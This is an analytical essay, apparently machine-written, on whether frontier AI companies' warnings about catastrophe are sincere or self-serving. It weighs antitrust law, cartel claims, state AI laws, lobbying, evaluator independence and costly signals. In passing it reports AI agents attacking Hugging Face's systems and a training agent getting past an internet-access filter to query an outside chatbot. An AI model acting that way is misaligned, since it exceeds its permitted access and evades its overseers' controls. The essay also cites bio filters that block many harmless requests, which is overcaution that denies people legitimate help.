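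If Sacks is right that there is a duopoly, voluntary restraint would be more useful, because only two companies would have to take part. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks two companies dominate progress at the frontier. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding ability. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had supported Amodei's essay in September. If Google keeps releasing models at that pace, restraint by Anthropic and OpenAI would gain little time.

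The New Indian Express describes a formal model of such races by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, whether two competitors should pause depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and whether the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, called Trust, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will keep going, so an agreement that each can verify would help. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The article argues that Amodei's essay assumes Subversion with China and relies too much on export controls, because in the model the laggard stops only when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe.

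Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a simpler version of Sacks's answer. He said companies should wait to release products until they know the products are safe, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). That wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved were running a research model that OpenAI had not released.

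### Whether the companies need an antitrust exemption

Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law to form a cartel. A few sentences later he suggested that they "agree not to build" superintelligence. Such an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI could break antitrust law, even though Sacks had just said they didn't need it suspended.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement between labs to pause could be an illegal restriction on output. Good intentions may not make it lawful. A professional society that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978.

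The companies can already cooperate on some things. A federal law on joint research gives them partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. But even before the September essay, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found real concern inside the companies that collaboration would attract antitrust regulators, and Anthropic had asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed.

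The exemption Amodei wanted is broader than he described. He asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. AI companies compete on several main things, and one is how fast they improve their products, so regulators have good reason to be suspicious.

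If Congress limited the pace of AI development by law, companies could comply without making any agreement with one another. Sacks's objection, which is strong against a private agreement, is therefore much weaker against a law. Amodei seems to prefer legislation, since he called regulation covering every American frontier company the most effective way to pace AI.

### The case that it would be a cartel

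The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would enrich established companies even if Amodei means well. In its view, heavy rules would keep out newcomers, so the leaders could spend less on new models without fear that more ambitious competitors would overtake them. The article compares this with a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression for companies to form trade associations to keep prices high.

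Slower progress could benefit AI companies by giving them longer to recover the cost of training each model. In a hypothetical example, a company spends $3 billion training a model and has to replace it after six months, so the model must earn $500 million a month to cover that cost. If every company slowed down and the model lasted nine months, it would need to earn only about $333 million a month. The companies could gain this way without raising prices or excluding competitors, and investors who complain about the cost of AI would welcome the change.

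But the leaders would keep the savings only if nobody outside the agreement took their customers. A developer of free open-weight models could use the extra three months to catch up. The American Conservative therefore suspects that the regulations are really aimed at open models, though it concedes that Amodei didn't mention them. It also argues that an agreement with China would restrain Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. China's government-run Global Times makes a similar accusation, calling the essay an attempt to restrain Chinese AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

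Embedded evaluators could also help enforce either a safety agreement or a cartel. In the nineteenth century, American railway companies lobbied for published rates partly because this made it harder for members of a cartel to offer secret discounts. The American Conservative argues that letting outsiders verify AI companies' commitments serves the same purpose. But any safety agreement would need such checks to work, so asking for them isn't good evidence of a cartel. Evidence that the companies wanted to discuss prices or divide up customers would be much stronger.

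Such checks may also be unreliable. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles under arms-control treaties, but a data centre training a new AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. If the limit binds only companies that admit evaluators, a secretive competitor gains from it.

### Whom the laws exempt

The state laws that companies have supported are much milder than Amodei's proposals. They also spare most small developers.

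California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

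The European Union's AI Act has no such revenue exemption. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties? | Who escapes them? | Are open models exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500m in revenue | Companies below either line, though small frontier developers keep some duties | No |
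| New York RAISE Act | Much the same group | Smaller companies and universities doing research | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of less powerful models | From some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk |

Training a model large enough to fall under SB 53 takes about 10²⁶ calculations, which would cost about $140 million before salaries or failed attempts. This estimate assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, for a total of about 69 million chip-hours, and that a chip-hour costs $2. A start-up that adds a customer-service tool to someone else's model is far below that threshold. But as chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover companies further from the frontier unless legislators raise it.

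The revenue exemption can also spare large companies whose models could be dangerous. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which was reportedly worth billions before it had a product, could train a very powerful model and still have too little revenue to face the heaviest duties. These laws would therefore be a poor way for Anthropic and OpenAI to stop well-funded challengers.

The concern is more serious for open models. SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights like any other release, which requires little more than paperwork. But a future law might require developers to monitor for misuse or withdraw a model when something goes wrong. Anthropic can do both with Claude, and it switched Fable 5 off worldwide in June. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the same rule could be expensive for developers of closed models but impossible for developers of open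 ones to follow.

A ban on open models could also hurt defenders. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM, to analyse the attack on its systems because the safeguards on Claude's models hindered the work.

### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. Critics have good reason to cite this testimony, because a licence is a classic barrier to entry. However, Altman also said the rules should not burden smaller companies and open-source projects, and OpenAI later lobbied mostly against binding rules.

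OpenAI had already tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. According to a 2023 report in Time, the company told European officials in 2022 that general systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. Mistral, whose leaders are much more sceptical of catastrophic risk, also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused.

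The clearest test was SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and therefore the companies whose leaders had been issuing warnings. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken it, partly by removing the state's power to sue before a catastrophe occurred. After they made many of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* observes that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might".

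A company that wanted to use regulation against smaller competitors should have liked a bill that covered only the most expensive models, unless it thought the bill would cost it more than it would cost them. OpenAI apparently thought it would, or believed its public argument that such rules belonged in federal law. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that it warned of catastrophe to get this kind of rule.

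Anthropic's later record is different. It endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead. Both companies welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic also helped pass SB 315, an Illinois law, and now wants mandatory testing. Frazier (2026) writes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that Amodei wants regulators to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier.

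Opponents of strict AI rules had most of the money, at least at first. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, though Meta's figure covers much besides AI. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state regulation and campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The figures for both groups are early commitments, not what they had spent by November's elections.

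### Federal law in place of state law

Companies can also protect themselves through pre-emption, in which a federal law prevents states from enforcing their own laws. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, but Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to block such laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a larger bill by 99 votes to one.

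In 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, because it gave up so much state law in return for its federal rules. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, objected, among other things, that the government would have to meet an enormously high standard before it could block a model.

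The draft is awkward for Anthropic, which says it wants tougher rules, but it doesn't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. Removing SB 53 and the RAISE Act would mainly produce savings for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others at the frontier, while most companies too small to be covered would gain nothing. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted lighter or more uniform duties for itself than that it wanted heavier ones for start-ups. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei was opposing broad pre-emption by November.

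### A catalogue of regulatory capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Trinity College Dublin, lists 27 ways in which the AI industry influences regulation, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and hiring former officials. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to develop the list. The researchers then looked for these methods in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports published around the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

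Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments in the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. None was that AI is too dangerous for small companies or open models. The list includes exaggerating what AI can do and minimising its harms, but not exaggerating its dangers. The closest item is "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety while doing little about it.

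The study has important limits. The other 25 articles came from a private discussion forum, and the researchers chose them because they concerned capture. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they identified no method in common until they discussed their answers. The news reports end in March 2025, before Anthropic's most prominent campaigns. The researchers don't claim that any of these methods changed a law. Even so, they looked for capture and mostly found companies resisting regulation, which is some evidence that demanding regulation had not been the industry's usual strategy.

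### Making competitors match

The lobbying record doesn't support the general claim that frontier companies sought rules to burden smaller competitors. Most frontier companies spent more effort resisting rules than asking for them, and the state laws that Anthropic supported exempt most of the companies it was supposedly trying to exclude. Anthropic more plausibly wanted to bind competitors of about its own size.

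A company that already pays for safety work gains if the law makes its competitors pay too. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had spent two years publishing the kind of safety plans the law requires, so compliance cost it little. A large competitor that had published nothing would have had more to do. Someone who sincerely wanted safer AI would support such a law, as would someone who only wanted to stop competitors from saving money by being careless.

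Embedded evaluators could create a larger gap. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October. For a challenger with $2 billion in annual revenue, the same contract would cost 10 per cent of revenue. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but a law that set a fixed standard based on Anthropic's arrangements could be a serious barrier.

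By contrast, Amodei asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic imposes on itself. This would delay his own company by at least 46 more days, and the competitors close behind it would be best placed to benefit.

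## Warnings from people outside the companies

The idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products has two testable implications. Nobody would have worried about the danger before those companies existed, and few people who don't profit from AI would worry about it now.

### A concern older than the companies

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in the journal Science that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and that the process would then run away. He concluded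 that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to help create superintelligent AI, but soon decided that the hard part was making it safe. Nick Bostrom published a paper on the problem in 2003, eleven years before his book *Superintelligence*. Both men were working on the problem before DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

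These dates show that the companies did not invent the fear, but the two have been linked from the start. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman himself wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

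### Hinton, Bengio and Coxon

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had thought that general AI was decades away but had shortened his estimate. He has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. When Andrew Ng blamed big companies for the fear of extinction, Hinton cited his departure in response. His departure does count against Ng's charge, but it wasn't a great sacrifice, since Hinton was 75 and told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so he wasn't resigning in protest.

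Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has spent most of his career at the University of Montreal. He leads the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. Backing the report doesn't mean endorsing every sentence, but those governments would probably not have backed it if they thought its subject was just marketing. Bengio does have a stake in the debate, because LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, raises money to develop safer AI. That gives him an interest in donors taking the danger seriously, but not in the price of Anthropic's shares.

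Jacob Coxon gave his warning the day he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and that employees' shares start to vest after six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He therefore gave up shares he would have owned two months later. That makes his resignation a costly signal, meaning it is evidence that he believed his warning, because someone who didn't would be unlikely to give up the shares.

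The details come from Coxon himself, and nobody has published how much the shares were worth. He still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he could profit if alarm raises the value of the whole industry. That seems an unlikely motive, however, since he suggested that a temporary pause might be necessary and, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

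Coxon's account is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of whether they are right. He trained models at the two companies for three years and heard many researchers talk about the danger, and the Anthropic researcher Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". This is direct evidence against the motive claim as it applies to researchers, but it is less useful for judging the executives who decide what to publish and when. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone trying to make the most damaging case possible would probably have left out.

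Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen in September because it had turned against data centres. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. So the number of views is no reason to trust Coxon more than Sharma.

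### Why most technology giants play the danger down

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that if warning about extinction benefits AI companies, most of the richest technology companies have been missing an opportunity. He had collected their leaders' statements on the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years since ChatGPT's release.

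Lovely's best evidence comes from a private meeting. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI, so at least one executive of a large company evidently expected alarm about AI to hurt him.

A critic could reply that warnings might benefit only companies that sell nothing but AI. In an invented example, a warning raises the value of a company's AI business by 10 per cent but makes politicians suspicious, which lowers the value of its other businesses by 1 per cent. A company with only an AI business, worth $100 billion, gains $10 billion. A company with an equally valuable AI business and $2 trillion of other businesses gains the same $10 billion but loses $20 billion. Under these assumptions, Altman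 would have reason to warn about AI and Nadella would not, which roughly matches how they acted in 2023.

This reply explains some companies better than others. Mistral sells only AI, yet its leaders have been dismissive of catastrophic risk. Musk warned about AI for years while most of his wealth came from cars and rockets. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Huang opposed it. Google and SpaceX have huge businesses outside AI. Huang's opposition does match his interests, because developers who slow down may buy fewer of his chips.

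Another, simpler explanation is that people who believed AI would transform the world were the most likely to found AI companies. They would talk about extinction more than the head of a software or retail business would, even if it earned them nothing. Altman's statements from before OpenAI existed fit this explanation better than the commercial one. An unnamed employee of a frontier company told Lovely that in private the founders' concern was usually genuine.

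Lovely also noticed that the warnings had softened as the companies grew. In late 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In October 2024, while Anthropic was seeking money, Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits. Lovely concluded that executives under pressure from investors and regulators prefer to sound optimistic. By 2026 the trend had reversed, and Amodei gave some of his most serious warnings two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. The reversal gives little support to critics who call the warnings salesmanship, because if they count both the optimism of 2024 and the alarm of 2026 as salesmanship, they can't use either as evidence of it.

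### Donors, evaluators and companies

LeCun and Gary Marcus argue that sincere outsiders such as Hinton and Bengio can enrich the companies by accident. Other critics say that many supposed outsiders are not independent of the companies. Their main example is METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a suitable embedded evaluator.

METR measures what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. It began as a team in the Alignment Research Center, run by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the team became a separate organisation in 2023. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that critics were attacking some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money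 to where it does the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

The most widely read attack on METR came from Kevin Bass, a Substack author. Bass (2026) wrote on X that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that this money supports METR. He argued that METR therefore can't let Anthropic fail and is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

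Parts of this are true. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that Moskovitz confirmed his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and said he gets "no personal benefit" from them. But Bass presented the $7.7 billion as a minimum when it is an upper limit. Forbes had estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which comes to $7.7 billion at May's $965 billion valuation.

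Bass's argument is weakest on the connection to METR. METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which advises Moskovitz on his donations. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier companies. The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy did give about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR's team was part of it. METR's list is also incomplete and includes pooled funds, whose original donors are hard to trace. But even if Good Ventures had supplied all of the $71 million that METR raised in six months of 2026, that would be less than 1 per cent of $7.7 billion, so the foundation could keep paying after a steep fall in Anthropic's shares.

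The donors METR names are better evidence for Bass's case than the one he chose. They include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives away much of his money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. Either may have sold his shares since, but these donors are a good place to start when checking whether Anthropic's investors help pay for METR.

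METR is also stricter about funding than it once was, and than some of its peers are. Barnes was once open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they provided less than half of METR's funding. Transluce, another evaluator, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Its head of governance is Conrad Stosz, the former official who complained that AI companies were writing their own auditing standards. He also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that writes standards for evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

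Personal ties are harder to rule out than financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

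Prospective jobs may matter more than friendships. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one assessor on METR's November report about Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. METR disclosed this, but under the Forum's standard it could still answer "No" when asked whether any evaluator worked for the company. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which finds that incentives like these bias auditors towards the management's view. The people best qualified to assess a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one, so a strict rule on competing interests would exclude many qualified assessors.

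METR also depends on the companies for free use of their models and, for its most in-depth work, for access to their offices and data. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports but can ask for the removal of some kinds of information. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms partly address an objection Gyges had made a month earlier, that METR had no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

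### An awkward report before the share sale

On 5 November, during the two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Publishing this estimate so close to the start of trading suggests that METR was not protecting Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

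The finding is some evidence of independence, though less than it first appears. It embarrassed a company that had just asked everyone to slow down, but prospective shareholders could also learn from it that Anthropic's technology was improving faster than ever. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading, so no share price can show which message investors took from it. A stricter test of independence would be a finding that made Anthropic look both dangerous and incompetent.

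Outsiders also could not fully check the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions but conceded "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details would help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement where critics question it.

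### Shared donors and shared arguments

Similar ties exist in government. Jason Matheny, one of Joe Biden's top technology advisers, hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, and he and they had links to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Such an investor might use charity to promote an investment, or might be worried about AI and therefore both fund groups that study the danger and buy shares in the company that seems most careful. Moskovitz's philanthropy was funding work on AI risk by 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, so this giving can't have begun as a way to promote Anthropic. But the philanthropy now has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's success increases the money it can give away.

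These ties make agreement among outsiders weaker evidence. Suppose again that a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that each warning is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Three independent warnings would raise her estimate to 75 per cent. If the second and third people were only repeating the first, her estimate should rise only to 25 per cent. The real case lies between these two. Hinton and Bengio can judge the technology for themselves, but most people who warn of extinction have read the same few books, and many work for groups with the same few donors.

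Some outsiders who warn about AI have also made forecasts that could discourage investors. In late 2025, after the disappointing release of GPT-5, Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio. Most of them expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had before, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. If Marcus is right that forecasts of imminent AGI attract investors, these people were making the companies look less valuable while still insisting on the danger.

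The companies did not invent the fear of AI, even if METR is not counted as independent. Turing gave his lecture 59 years before DeepMind was founded, and Hinton and Bengio disagree with Ng. But the companies choose when to voice the fear and which remedy to propose. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Altman and Amodei did not sign. A year later, Amodei proposed a remedy that would slow the leading companies down but let them keep building.

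## What the companies gave up and what they kept

Amodei's remedy would burden Anthropic if Congress adopted it, but proposing it required almost no sacrifice, so an executive who feared catastrophe and one who only wanted to sell AI could both have done so. Decisions that lost a company money, time or control are better evidence of what its leaders believe, unless the company would have made them for other reasons.

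### How an act can be evidence of a belief

One hypothesis is that the people who run a frontier AI company are concerned enough about catastrophe to make decisions against their own interests. The other is that they aren't. Even under the second hypothesis, their concern could be sincere, just as a smoker can believe that cigarettes kill people and still buy another packet.

Jacob Coxon's resignation was a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea behind such signals in 1973. A degree can tell employers something about an applicant even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as capable students find it easier to complete. A signal is informative only if people who have the quality in question are more willing to send it than people who don't, so a high cost alone isn't enough. If every AI company would stop training after a serious accident, stopping isn't evidence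 that a company is unusually concerned about safety, even if it costs millions.

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of an act if the concern is strong, divided by its probability if the concern is weak. A reader can multiply the odds she started with by this ratio to get her new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(act if concern is strong) / P(act if concern is weak)

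The probabilities in the table are invented, and each row assumes she starts at 50 per cent.

| What the company did | Probability if concern is strong | Probability if concern is weak | Likelihood ratio | Her belief that concern is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety essay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Made a costly pause | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| Made the pause and broke a pledge | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.05 × 0.6 | 3 | 75% |

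The essay barely changes her view of how concerned the company is, because a company with weak concern is nearly as likely to publish one as a company with strong concern. The pause makes her much more confident that the concern is strong. The broken pledge is twice as likely if the concern is weak, so it lowers her confidence, but not to where it was before the pause.

She can multiply the ratios only if the acts are independent, meaning that once she knows how strong the concern is, one act doesn't make the other more likely. Two independent pauses would raise her estimate to 97 per cent. If a single accident caused both, the second pause adds little evidence, and her estimate should stay near 86 per cent.

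An executive may also have mixed motives, wanting both to be rich and for humanity to survive. These two wishes usually don't conflict, and the hypotheses are about what happens when they do.

Five tests help tell the hypotheses apart. The first is what the company gave up, and the second is whether executives say the same things in private as in public. An executive who invented a danger for customers would have no reason to worry about it in his diary. The third is whether the company has bound itself, since a promise it can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is much weaker evidence. The fourth is timing, because warnings that appear before share sales and stop afterwards look like salesmanship. The fifth is whether the company lets outsiders check its products, including outsiders it didn't choose, as it should if it thinks they are dangerous.

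### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them that involved tools. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

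Anthropic made similar but smaller sacrifices in August, when it halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI takes in about $4.2 billion a month, based on an annual run rate of almost $50 billion. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5 per cent, each month without it cost the company about $210 million. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and by late October thezvi already expected a version 6.2, so the company had probably lost some months of those extra sales rather than a whole product.

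Liability also explains much of this conduct. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and tougher action from regulators. Even a company with weak concern might well have paused. If the probability that such a company would pause was 0.2 instead of 0.05, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, and the reader's belief rises only to 60 per cent. Reputation may explain the shelved model even better, because a bank wouldn't want to buy an agent that ignored the limits on its authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the pause when asked about the company's motives. OpenAI therefore got some publicity from the pause, though that doesn't make the pause insincere.

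Actions that weren't forced by an accident would be better evidence. Amodei listed several in October 2026, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which thezvi reproduced. One was the delay of Mythos. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and Amodei said this probably sacrificed "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. He also listed Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries.

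Anthropic gave up a good deal through some of these acts, but they are weak evidence that it fears human extinction. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over surveillance and weapons, and its refusal to serve Chinese-controlled firms has more to do with rivalry between states. A company could take both positions without believing that AI might escape human control.

The filters on biological questions are more relevant. Anthropic wants to miss almost no dangerous request, so it also blocks many harmless ones. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, said that other biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Liability could explain why any company would have filters, since a biological attack planned with Claude could ruin Anthropic, but not why Anthropic's would be stricter than those of competitors who face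 the same danger. If Amodei's account of those competitors is right, this difference is some of the best evidence on his list.

### What founders wrote in private

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case made public many messages the founders had not written for customers. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk by email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This matches what Altman was saying publicly that year. But Musk was rich and well known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his support, so even this private message was partly a pitch.

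In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and others that the company should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI. He discussed the danger that an unscrupulous person might use published work to build a powerful system. He added that sharing everything was the best strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. He made both a safety argument and a business argument, and gave no sign that he saw a conflict between them.

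A message from September 2017 is stronger evidence of concern. Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they feared a corporate structure that could give him absolute control of AGI. They risked losing their most important backer by writing this, and Musk left the board a few months later. The message could also have been an argument about who would run the company. In his private notes that year, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion.

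The lawsuit was a good opportunity to find an AI equivalent of the cigarette makers' 1953 meeting, but the messages that drew the most attention contain no plan to invent or exaggerate a danger for profit. This is modest evidence against the crude claim about motive. But the lawyers were looking for evidence about OpenAI's non-profit status, so they had less reason to search for discussions of marketing. The best-known messages also date from OpenAI's early years, and executives may have written differently once they had a product and a valuation to protect.

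### Giving the money away

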